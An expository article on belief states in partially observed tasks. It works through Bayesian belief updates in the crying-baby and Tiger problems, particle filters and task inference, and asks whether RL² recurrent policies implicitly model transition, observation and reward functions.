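# Belief states in meta-learned recurrent policies: what a state estimator must model in a partially observed task

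## Partially observed tasks and recurrent policies

In a partially observed task, an agent must act on incomplete and often noisy evidence about the state of its environment. A robot crossing an office building faces such a task if its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. The standard mathematical form is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which came out of operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the account of POMDPs that artificial intelligence researchers still cite.

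The same form fits a newer kind of agent, a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Its designers train it only on reward, over many related tasks, until it can adapt to a new task without further changes to its weights. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) argued that such a network adapts by estimating what it cannot observe, and that it needs a model of its environment to do so.

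A POMDP has seven main parts. *Crying Baby*, a small teaching example from algorithmsbooks, specifies each of them. A carer looks after a baby who sometimes gets hungry. The carer can observe only crying, not hunger.

| Part | Meaning | In the crying-baby task |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the environment can be in | Hungry, sated |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Feed, sing, ignore |
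| Observations | What the agent can perceive | Crying, quiet |
| Transition function (P) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | Feeding always leaves the baby sated. Under singing or ignoring, a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 10%, and a hungry one stays hungry |
| Observation function (O) | The probability of each observation, given the action and the state reached | After feeding or ignoring, a hungry baby cries with probability 80% and a sated one with 10%. During singing the figures are 90% and 0% |
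| Reward function (R) | The reward for each state, action and next state | −10 whenever the baby is hungry, a further −5 for feeding, a further −0.5 for singing |
| Discount factor | How much of its worth a reward keeps for each step of delay | 0.9 |

The transition function is assumed to be Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35%, so later rewards still matter a good deal. For example, feeding a hungry baby incurs a penalty of 15 in that step, while ignoring it incurs only 10. But an ignored baby stays hungry, and the penalty of 10 recurs at every step until the agent feeds it.

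### Why the latest observation is not enough

If the carer could see hunger directly, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) could choose the right action from the current state alone. When hunger is hidden, the latest observation can't replace the state, because the probability of hunger after a cry depends on what happened earlier. A policy that feeds the baby when it cries and otherwise leaves it alone ignores this history. Right after a feed the baby is certainly sated, but a sated baby still cries 10% of the time. If the carer then ignores the baby for one step and hears crying, the probability of hunger is about 47%. After a second ignored step with more crying, it rises to about 90%. If the baby had been quiet during the first ignored step, the probability after the same cry at the end of the second would be only about 53%.

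If the robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues chose actions from its current observation alone, it would do the same thing at every spot in the building that looks the same. Choosing actions partly at random helps a little, since a deterministic rule tends to get stuck in loops. But Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman observe in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that two states may look alike and yet call for different actions, so even the best policy without memory can do arbitrarily badly.

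So the agent needs memory. It could choose actions using the whole sequence of past actions and observations, but this record grows at every step. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that a practical controller should use a summary that does not grow.

### Belief states, estimators and policies

The belief state is such a summary, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the baby task, the probability of hunger is enough to specify it. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief state can replace the full history because, once the agent has computed it correctly, past actions and observations provide no further information about the current state. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for choosing actions, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that is relevant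 to that choice.

A single best guess would be shorter still, but it leaves out the degree of uncertainty, which can affect what to do. The baby is probably sated whether the probability of hunger is 47% or 2% (roughly the figure after a feed and one step in which the carer ignores the baby and it stays quiet), but a sensible carer might well treat those two cases differently. Uncertainty also affects whether to seek information. Singing does not relieve hunger, but a sated baby never cries during a song, so a cry then shows that the baby is hungry. The POMDP framework evaluates information-gathering actions like any others, by their immediate reward and what they lead to, and they are not always worth taking. With the numbers above and no fixed end to the task, the best policy never sings, although it does in some versions with a limited number of steps.

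An agent that works with beliefs has two parts, a state estimator and a policy. The estimator computes a new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. The policy maps that belief alone to an action, so all the agent's memory is in the estimator. Engineers call this division filtering and control, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats the two as complementary parts of one problem.

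When the transition and observation functions are known, the estimator is easy to derive, at least in principle. Cassandra and colleagues build it directly from those two functions with Bayes' rule. The best policy is much harder to find, because it must specify an action for each of infinitely many beliefs. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, call exact planning over beliefs generally intractable for all but the simplest tasks. That is one reason to train a network instead of solving the problem exactly. The other is that the designer often does not know the transition and observation functions.

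### Model-free and model-based control

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, an agent can be model-free or model-based. A model-free agent chooses actions using stored values or habits built up from past rewards. A model-based agent uses a model, chiefly the transition and reward functions, to predict the consequences of each action, and chooses an action by comparing the predictions. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that stored values take little computation to consult but are inflexible, whereas planning requires a computationally intensive search but can respond quickly to a change in the environment.

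Suppose two carers have looked after the baby for a month, one relying on stored values and the other on a model. A doctor tells them that the baby's probability of becoming hungry at each step has just risen from 10% to 30%. The model-based carer can change that number in the model and work out a new routine before the next cry. The model-free carer has nowhere to enter the new probability, and will care for the baby poorly for a fair number of evenings before the stored values change.

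These labels apply both to training algorithms and to the agents they produce, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. Zhu defines model-free reinforcement learning as learning policies or values directly from experience without explicitly constructing a predictive model. This definition describes how a network is trained and leaves open what it computes when it acts. Zhu adds that good decisions often require a policy to capture relevant aspects of the environment implicitly. An agent trained with a model-free algorithm could therefore still contain something that deserves to count as a model.

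### How RL² trains a recurrent policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on one task, usually with a lot of experience. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a single agent on a family of tasks so that it learns how to adapt to any of them. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes two nested loops, an outer loop that learns across tasks and an inner loop that adapts within one.

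RL² is the standard recurrent form of this. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced the name, short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", in *RL²*. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) described much the same set-up in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and Alver and Precup use the name RL² for both.

Wang and colleagues' simplest experiment illustrates the procedure with a two-armed bandit, which is like a pair of slot machines that each pay 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. For each new task, the experimenters draw the two probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and do not reveal them. The network then gets 100 pulls. At each pull, it receives its last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. It updates its internal state from these inputs and outputs a probability of choosing each arm. In tasks with something to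 look at, the network also receives the current observation. The outer loop, a model-free algorithm called advantage actor-critic, adjusts the network's weights over 20,000 bandit tasks to increase total reward.

Then the experimenters freeze the weights, so that only the network's activity can change, and present 300 new tasks. The network still does better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known hand-designed bandit algorithms, but worse than the Gittins index, the strongest method in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues withhold the last reward from the inputs, performance drops to chance. This is expected if the network adapts through its activity, because with fixed weights and no reward input, it has no information about which arm is better.

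The two founding papers both keep the internal state for as long as the task lasts, but their wording can mislead because they use "episode" differently. Duan and colleagues let the agent play several episodes of the same task in a row, which together make up a trial. They carry the internal state over between episodes and reset it only when a new trial, and so a new task, begins. Wang and colleagues reset it at the start of each "episode", but they use that word for the entire run on one task. Duan and colleagues also give the agent a flag that marks the end of an episode.

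The outer loop maximises reward over the whole run on a task, so the agent can learn to explore without a separate bonus for searching. One of Duan and colleagues' tests puts the agent in a random maze with a target, and keeps the maze and the target fixed for several episodes. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the need to explore quickly is already implicit in the objective.

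Whether to call any of this learning is partly a matter of taste. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* thought the phenomenon was exactly what one should expect, since in other settings people call conditioning on observations "adaptation" and don't find it strange. This view has some merit, because a frozen network whose behaviour depends on what it has observed so far is doing what an agent in a partially observed task has to do. In the bandit experiment, the agent can't observe which task it is in, and Duan and colleagues had already written that the agent must act according to its belief about this.

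### Alver and Precup's thesis

Alver and Precup took that way of speaking literally and matched it to the parts of the network. The recurrent core of their RL² agent is an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network), and a policy layer turns the LSTM's activity into action probabilities. They hypothesize that the LSTM is the state estimator. It receives the current observation, the last reward, the last action and its own previous activity, and its new activity serves as the new belief state. The policy layer is then a policy over beliefs. Neither component is designed for its role, so the roles would have to emerge from training on reward.

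Their argument has three steps:

1. The activity of a trained RL² agent acts as a belief state.
2. An accurate belief update requires an accurate model of the transition, observation and reward functions.
3. A trained RL² agent must therefore model those functions, and model-based behaviour is only to be expected from it, even though a model-free algorithm trained it.

These steps do not have equal support. Alver and Precup support the claim that the activity acts as a belief state with experiments in two small environments, a bandit and a corridor. The requirement for P, O and R rests on the form of Bayes' rule, and they state it in one sentence beneath the update formula. They discuss model-based behaviour in a single paragraph of their closing discussion, after listing five earlier findings that they think the same view explains. There they refer to Wang and colleagues' finding that an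 RL² agent's choices on the two-step task, an experiment borrowed from neuroscience, showed the pattern that researchers conventionally interpret as model-based. Wang and colleagues warned that other interpretations were possible.

Alver and Precup did not test this last step. They designed their experiments to find out what information the network carries from one episode to the next, and did not look for the three functions inside the network or check for look-ahead. The paragraph's reasoning also has a gap. An estimator needs the transition function to work out the environment's current state, while a planner needs it to work out which states various actions would lead to. A network might estimate the current state without ever predicting the results of actions, and its choices might still look like a planner's.

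## How the belief update uses the transition, observation and reward functions

Alver and Precup base the requirement for P, O and R on the belief-update formula, which also shows what each function contributes and when an agent can leave one out.

### Deriving the update

Suppose an agent holds a belief b, in which b(s) is the probability of state s. It takes action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ that the agent can't see. The agent then receives an observation o and, in some tasks, a reward r that it can also see. The new belief b′(s′) is the probability of s′ given all of this:

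b′(s′) = Pr(s′, o, r | b, a) / Pr(o, r | b, a)

Since the agent doesn't know which state it started from, the numerator is a sum over every possible starting state s, with weight b(s). For any one starting state, the probability of reaching s′, seeing o and receiving r is the product of three probabilities, one for each event. This gives the full update:

b′(s′) = η Σₛ P(s′|s,a) O(o|s′,a) Pr(r|s,a,s′) b(s)

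- P(s′|s,a) comes from the transition function and O(o|s′,a) from the observation function.
- Pr(r|s,a,s′) is the probability of the reward for that particular move, and comes from R. If R assigns one fixed number to each move, this factor is 1 when the number equals r and 0 otherwise, so a reward strikes out every move that would have paid something else.
- η is one divided by Pr(o, r | b, a). It is the same for every s′, so the agent can compute everything else first and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Any factor that takes the same value for all states therefore cancels out.

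The product form requires that, given s′ and the last action, the observation does not depend on anything earlier. It also requires that the reward and the observation are independent given the action and the two states, a condition that Izadi (2007) states explicitly in *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. If one equipment fault could distort both, multiplying the two factors would count the same evidence twice. The choice of action reveals nothing new about s, because the agent based that choice on b.

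Where the agent does not see its reward, the reward factor drops out. O does not depend on the starting state, so it can move outside the sum, and the update splits into two steps:

Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) = η O(o|s′,a) b̄(s′)

The prediction step uses only P, and the agent can carry it out before the observation arrives. The correction step then uses O to raise the probability of states that make the observation likely and lower the probability of the rest. If the agent can see the reward, the correction uses that too, but the reward's factor can depend on the starting state as well as the new one, so in general it has to stay inside the sum over starting states.

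### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their methods with a task small enough to work by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening that door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 85% and from the other side with probability 15%. Listening leaves the tiger where it is. As soon as the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

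The agent begins with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. It listens and hears a growl on the left. The correction step gives 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075 for right. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.85 and 0.15. After a second growl on the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.97.

The prediction step changed nothing here because the tiger stayed put. If the tiger instead switches doors with probability 0.1 between the two growls, it could be on the left because it was there and stayed, or because it was on the right and moved. The predicted belief that it is on the left is therefore 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the second growl raises it to 0.95.

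| What the agent assumes | After the first growl | Before the second | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger stays put, hearing 85% accurate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Tiger switches with probability 0.1, hearing 85% accurate | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tiger stays put, hearing 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

P lowers the belief only from 0.97 to 0.95 when the two growls agree, but it matters more when they conflict. If the second growl comes from the right, an agent that assumes a stationary tiger returns to 0.50 because the growls cancel. An agent that allows for switching arrives at 0.38, because the tiger may have moved since the first growl and the second therefore counts for more. With a stationary tiger, the order of the growls doesn't matter, only how many more come from one side than the other. The best plan that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for the standard problem is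 therefore to keep listening until one side is two growls ahead, then open the other door.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of the paper mistakenly omitted the prediction step, which uses P. Their estimator sits outside a language model and passes it the current belief, and the Tiger problem was one of their two test tasks. In the standard Tiger problem, the error would have no effect while the agent only listened. But if the agent heard two growls on the left and then opened the right-hand door, the tiger's new position would be random, so the belief should return to 0.50. Without the prediction step, the belief would stay at 0.97, and the agent would immediately open the same door again, with an even chance of meeting the tiger.

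### What a wrong observation function does

The last row of the table shows an agent that underestimates how accurate its hearing is. It hears correctly 85% of the time but assumes 70%. After the same two growls, its belief is 0.84 instead of 0.97. The agent's experience of those two steps is the same as before, so the whole gap comes from the wrong number in O.

The gap between these beliefs changes what the agent should do. At a belief of 0.97, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about 6.7. At 0.84 it is about −7, so listening again, for a reward of −1, looks much better. With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The agent that underestimates the accuracy of its hearing reaches that threshold only when it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other.

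That mistake makes the agent listen slightly longer than it needs to. The opposite mistake loses far more reward. If the agent's hearing is 65% accurate but it assumes 85%, two growls on the left bring its belief that the tiger is there to 0.97, when the correct figure is 0.78. It then opens the right-hand door expecting a reward of 6.7, but loses about 15 on average. In the optimal plan that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for an agent that knows its hearing is 65% accurate, the agent waits until it has heard five more growls from one side than from the other.

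### When the reward belongs in the update

The estimator Kaelbling and colleagues describe does not use rewards. Izadi and Precup (2005) argued in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this can waste evidence, because a reward may help distinguish hidden states.

In the crying-baby task, a carer who ignores the baby for two steps after a feed and hears crying both times puts the probability of hunger at about 90% from the cries alone. If the carer could also see the penalty for the second step, they would know whether the baby was hungry when that step began. If the penalty is 10, the baby was already hungry, and since an ignored baby stays hungry, the probability of hunger is now 100%. If there is no penalty, the baby was still sated at that point, and the probability drops to 47%.

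R therefore belongs in the update when the agent sees its rewards as it acts, and when those rewards distinguish between states that the observations leave open. The standard Tiger problem fails the second condition. Listening gives a reward of −1 whichever door hides the tiger, so the reward factor is the same for both states and cancels. Opening a door does reveal where the tiger was, but the tiger is then placed at random, so the reward doesn't help the agent locate it. If the tiger instead stayed behind its door 90% of the time, an agent that opened the left-hand door and received −100 would have a belief of 0.90 that the tiger was still on the left. This belief would come entirely from R and P, because what the agent hears after opening a door is unrelated to where the tiger is.

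In a thesis, Izadi measured the effect in five standard test problems. An agent took random actions for 100 steps, and Izadi tracked the entropy of its belief, a measure of its uncertainty, with and without the reward factor, averaging over five runs. In three of the problems, the beliefs that used rewards were considerably less uncertain. One of these, a line of four states with two goals, has only one possible observation, so the reward is the agent's only evidence apart from its own actions. In the other two, a small grid and a shuttle-docking task, there was no noticeable difference because the rewards added little or nothing to what the observations already revealed.

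Better beliefs sometimes also led to better plans. In a network-management problem, the value of the best policy from a uniform starting belief rose from 293 to 340, although the solver took about 27% longer because it had more kinds of evidence to consider. In the grid, the value did not change. In the shuttle task, with ten steps to go, the computed value was slightly lower with rewards than without (11.2 against 12.0). Extra information can't make an optimal policy worse, since the agent can ignore it, so the drop probably comes from the computation.

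Some researchers are uneasy about treating rewards as evidence. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) describes rewards as a construct for ranking behaviour on a task, not an intrinsic part of the environment. A designer who shares this view might worry about an agent that relies on rewards to work out where it is, since rewards may not be available after training.

The estimator therefore needs to model R only if the observation includes the reward. Alver and Precup write that it may or may not, and they give the formula with all three functions for the case in which it does. RL² fits that case because its network receives the last reward as an input. A recurrent policy could instead be trained on rewards without ever receiving them as inputs, and its estimator would then not need the reward factor.

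### The reward function and the value of actions

R has another role, which does not depend on whether the agent sees its rewards. It determines how much each action is worth. Kaelbling and colleagues define the expected immediate reward of an action under a belief as an average over the possible states:

ρ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s,a)

In the Tiger problem, this formula gives an expected reward of −45 for opening a door at a belief of 0.50, −6.5 for opening the right-hand door at 0.85, and −1 for listening at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a belief computed from correct P and O gives the true probabilities of the states, so the formula gives the true expected reward, even though the agent may seem to earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state. An agent with a wrong model, such as the one that overrated its hearing, has no such guarantee.

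An error in R can distort how an agent values actions without affecting its belief update. For example, if an agent in the standard Tiger problem thinks the reward for opening the tiger's door is −10 instead of −100, its belief after one growl is still correct, at 0.85, because the rewards in this problem are not informative. But it now values opening the opposite door at 7, so it opens that door far too soon. Similarly, if a trained network's choices reflect the size of possible rewards and penalties, this shows that R has shaped its policy, but not that its state estimator uses R.

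### Exact updating in large state spaces

With two states, an update takes a few multiplications. A four-state example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the work grows. A robot is in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. It can observe only whether it is on the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. At first, the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares.

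| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east and not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After doing the same again | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Not seeing the goal is also evidence about the agent's position. It rules out the third square and, after two attempted moves, makes the far end most likely. To compute these probabilities, the estimator has to consider four starting squares for each of four destinations, or 16 combinations per step.

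In general, n states can require n² combinations, which is manageable only when n is small. The number of states multiplies with every feature of the environment that the agent can't see. Twenty hidden yes-or-no features give about a million states and, in the worst case, about a trillion combinations at every step. If the hidden state is continuous, such as a position or a speed, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no convenient solution. Planning over beliefs is a separate difficulty. In the Tiger problem, for example, updating the belief is trivial, but finding the best policy takes work.

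Engineers have long avoided the problem in some cases with the Kalman filter, which represents a belief by a mean and a spread. This works well when the belief has a single peak. But Kaelbling and colleagues point out that their office robot's belief may be split almost entirely between the north-east corners of the fourth and seventh floors. The mean would then place the robot around the fifth or sixth floor, where it almost certainly isn't.

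### Particle filters

A particle filter can represent such a belief. It replaces the full distribution with a collection of specific guesses about the hidden state, called particles, each with a weight. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the idea is to place more particles where the probability is high, so that little computation goes to states the agent has practically ruled out. Each update has up to three stages:

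1. The filter moves every particle to a new state by a random draw from P.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability, under O, of what the agent has just observed.
3. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, it resamples, copying the heavy particles and discarding the light ones.

Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, used this method in a task called Ant Tag. A simulated four-legged robot must find and touch a moving target in a square pen nine units wide, and can detect the target only within three units. The filter keeps 100 particles, each a possible position of the target, and moves them by the same rule as the target. When the robot detects the target, particles near the sighting gain weight. When it detects nothing, the filter cuts the weight of every particle within range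 to a tenth of its value, for the same reason that not seeing the goal lowered the probability of the third square in the corridor. The filter resamples when the weights are so uneven that the 100 particles are equivalent to fewer than 50 equally weighted ones.

Gupta and colleagues trained policies on these beliefs and compared several ways of turning the particles into network inputs. When they trained each policy and its encoder together from reward alone, the best version tagged the target in 87% of episodes. A policy that received only the mean and covariance of the particles tagged it in 55%, and one that received the last eight raw observations did so in 2%. A short window of observations can therefore perform very poorly, but eight steps is very little in an episode of up to 400. The experiment did not include a recurrent network, so it does not show how well a learned memory would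 have done.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits of particle filters. First, the number of particles needed to keep the weights from collapsing onto a few of them may grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. Second, resampling only copies existing particles, so repeated resampling can leave the filter with only a handful of distinct states, a failure called impoverishment. This is especially hard to undo when the hidden state never changes. If the tiger stays put and every surviving particle has it on the left, no number of growls from the right will bring back the possibility that it is on the right.

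Adding particles also doesn't correct a wrong model. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) combines a particle filter with a model the agent learns as it goes, and accounts separately for the error from the learned model and the error from using a finite number of particles. With a million particles and an assumed accuracy of 70%, the Tiger agent would still have a belief of 0.84 after two growls. The particles approximate the sum in the update formula, but the filter still needs P to move them and O to weight them.

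Solinas and colleagues address impoverishment with a partly learned filter. One network compresses the weighted particles into a fixed-length vector, and another generates new particles from that vector at the next step. The filter then moves these particles with the task's transition function P, weights them with its observation function O, and compresses them again. Because each step starts with new particles, losses from resampling do not build up, although a single very surprising observation can still wipe out the belief. In PocMan, a partially observed version of Pac-Man, networks predicted future reward more accurately from this vector than from summary statistics of an ordinary filter with 16 times as many particles.

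The LSTM in an RL² agent also carries a fixed-length vector from step to step, but unlike the filter Solinas and colleagues use, it isn't given P and O. If the LSTM computes the same kind of belief, training must have encoded in its weights whatever it uses in place of P and O.

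## When the hidden state is the task itself

In the crying-baby task and the Tiger problem, P, O and R were fixed, and the agent had to estimate the environment's current state. An RL² agent faces a family of tasks, each of which can have its own P, O and R. Within a task, it may fully observe the environment's state, but it can't observe which task it is in.

### Turning a family of tasks into one task

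Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, make the unknown task part of the state. The full state becomes a pair (x, i), where x is the visible state and i is the task identity. At the start, the trainer draws i from a distribution p(i) over the family, and from then on it stays fixed. The agent sees x at every step and never sees i. The functions of this larger task follow from those of its members:

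- **Transition:** x changes according to the current task's own function, Pᵢ(x′|x,a), while i stays the same.
- **Observation:** the agent sees x′ exactly, but gets no direct information about i.
- **Reward:** the probability of reward r is Rᵢ(r|x,a,x′), which comes from the current task's reward function.

Alver and Precup write the state in the same way, but also handle agents that play several episodes of one task. Whenever an episode other than the last would end, the environment instead returns the agent to a starting position. A whole trial is then one long run through a single POMDP, and i never changes during it. What the network learned about i in the first episode is still true in the second, so it has to carry its activity over from one episode to the next.

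The idea is much older than RL². *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces it to control theorists of the early 1960s, who wanted to control a system while learning its parameters. One can treat the unknown parameters as hidden states and apply POMDP methods to them. The resulting model is usually called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021), in *VariBAD*, describe it as a special case of planning over beliefs in which the hidden part stays constant within a task. *METTA* (2026), on memory-based adaptation, still connects meta-RL with POMDPs and Bayesian reinforcement learning in this way.

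### The posterior over tasks

The belief update for this larger task is simpler than the general one. The general update sums over every state the agent might have started from. Here the agent knows x, and the task can't change, so the only state that could have led to (x′, i) is (x, i). The sum shrinks to a single term. The observation factor is 1 for the x′ that the agent actually saw, whatever the task, so it drops out. This leaves

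b′(i) ∝ Pᵢ(x′|x,a) Rᵢ(r|x,a,x′) b(i)

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The distribution before any experience, p(i), is the prior, and the updated distribution is the posterior. The estimator is comparing how well each task's functions predicted what just happened. A task gains probability if its functions made the latest move and reward more likely than the candidates did on average, and loses probability otherwise.

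Suppose a robot is on a floor that is equally likely to be firm or slippery. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 on a firm floor and 0.5 on a slippery one. Rewards are the same on both, so the reward factor cancels from the belief update.

| After | Firm | Slippery | Belief that the floor is firm | Probability that the next move succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
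| One success | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| One failure | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

A failure moves the belief further than a success does because a failure is five times as likely on a slippery floor as on a firm one, while a success is only 1.8 times as likely on a firm floor as on a slippery one. After one failure, the robot needs three successes before the floor is again more likely to be firm, with a probability of 0.54.

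The last column is the average of the two floors' success rates, weighted by the belief. In the Bayes-adaptive formulation described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), planning uses this average as the transition function. After one success the average is 0.76, which isn't the success rate of either floor.

Because i never changes, the order of events doesn't matter, just as with the growls of a stationary tiger. The agent's choices aren't evidence about i either. Humplik and colleagues prove that the policy cancels from the posterior, since after a given history, an agent that can't see i is equally likely to choose a given action in any task. A cautious robot and a reckless one that go through the same sequence of moves and outcomes should therefore end up with the same belief.

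An agent's actions affect what evidence it gets. A robot that stands still learns nothing about the floor, because the result would be the same under both candidates. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which one cell of a known region holds a hidden goal. Each cell the agent visits without finding the goal rules out one task. The Bayes-optimal strategy, which has the highest expected return given the prior, is to sweep systematically through the remaining cells. A common shortcut, posterior sampling, picks one possible goal at random from the current belief, walks straight to it, and then updates the belief. This wastes steps on cells the agent has already checked. With 15-step episodes, from the second episode on the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was, while posterior sampling needed six episodes.

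### Counting wins and losses

The floor has two candidate tasks, while a two-armed bandit with unknown payout rates has infinitely many, one for each pair of rates between 0 and 1. The agent can't store a probability for every pair. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note that when the arms are independent, it is enough to remember the number of successes and failures for each arm.

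Suppose one arm has produced two wins and a loss. An arm with payout rate θ produces that sequence with probability θ²(1 − θ). If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the posterior over θ is proportional to the same expression, and its average is

∫θ³(1 − θ)dθ / ∫θ²(1 − θ)dθ = (1/20) / (1/12) = 0.6

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The general rule for a uniform prior is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2). The estimate is a little below the observed frequency of two in three because three pulls are weak evidence, and it would be 0.5 for an arm that the agent had never tried.

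The counts can't give the chance of a win without a prior. In a different casino, each arm might pay out either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal probability. After two wins and a loss, there is a 90% probability that the arm is one that pays out 90% of the time, and the estimated chance of a win on the next pull is 82%. An agent that moved between the two casinos could still count wins and losses in the same way, but it would need a different rule for converting the counts into probabilities.

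The agent also has to keep the counts, not just the estimates. An arm with 299 wins and 199 losses has an estimate of 0.6 too, but there is little left to learn about it. With one pull remaining, the two arms are equally good. With a hundred remaining, the arm with only three pulls is more attractive, because it may turn out to be much better than 0.6, and if it turns out to be worse, the agent can switch back. Exact planning takes this into account, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains, because the counts are part of the state and future rewards depend on their future values.

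### Tasks with a hidden state of their own

The agent may also be unable to observe part of a task's state. In *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021), the agent has to estimate the hidden task and the hidden state at once. The sum over starting states is then needed again, because the agent no longer knows x.

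Suppose the carer in the crying baby problem takes on a new baby who is equally likely to be one of two types. When sated, a placid baby becomes hungry with probability 10% at each step, and a ravenous one with probability 30%. The carer feeds the baby, ignores it for one step and hears crying. The probability that the baby is hungry is now 67%, and the probability that it is ravenous has risen from 50% to 65%. These two beliefs are linked, because the probability that the baby is ravenous is 75% if it is hungry but only 44% if it is sated.

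A carer who kept one number for hunger and another for the baby's type would lose the link between them. Akuzawa and colleagues accept this loss. Their network outputs separate distributions for the state and the task, which are easier to learn and interpret. On simulated robot tasks, their agent needed less training data than earlier methods and performed better in the end, so the simplification can't have done much harm there.

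### What the weights hold and what the activity holds

Alver and Precup write that the agent's estimator has to model the functions "of the current task". An RL² network's weights are the same in every task, so they can't model the current one by themselves. If the network does compute the posterior, its weights must encode the family's candidate functions Pᵢ and Rᵢ (or an equivalent rule, like the one for reading the counters) and the prior over them, while its activity encodes the current posterior. Together, the weights and activity model the current task. For example, to predict that the robot's next move will succeed with probability 0.76, an agent needs the success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, which it learned in training, and the belief of 0.64, which it formed during the current task.

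The two parts would fail differently. If someone wiped the robot's activity after its first success, its belief would return to 0.50, but its weights would still encode how firm and slippery floors behave, so it could start estimating again. If someone changed its weights so that it took the success rate on a firm floor to be 0.7, one success would raise the belief only to 0.58, and every later update would also be wrong.

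Mikulik and colleagues describe a network with fixed weights as a state machine. One function turns the old internal state and the latest input into a new state, and another turns them into an output. Because the weights fix both functions, everything that distinguishes one run from another must be in the internal state.

Zintgraf and colleagues built an agent in which the division is explicit. All tasks share one network that predicts transitions and another that predicts rewards. Both also take a short vector that describes the task, and a recurrent network computes a distribution over that vector from the agent's experience. The shared networks can have millions of parameters while the task vector stays small. An RL² agent has no such partition, so its LSTM has to represent both what the tasks share and which task it is in. Whether training produces a posterior in the LSTM's activity is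 an empirical question.

### Why training on average return favours inference

RL² training never shows the network a correct belief, so it isn't obvious why one should appear. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the main theoretical reason, which is easiest to see when the network is trained to predict rather than to act.

Suppose a network is trained to predict whether the second move will succeed, using 500 runs on firm floors and 500 on slippery ones. The first move succeeds in about 450 of the firm runs and 250 of the slippery ones. The network receives the same inputs in all 700 of these runs, so it must make the same prediction. The second move then succeeds in about 405 of the 450 firm runs and 125 of the 250 slippery ones, or 530 out of 700. If the network is trained with log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to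 what actually happened), its best single prediction is a success probability of 530/700, or about 0.76.

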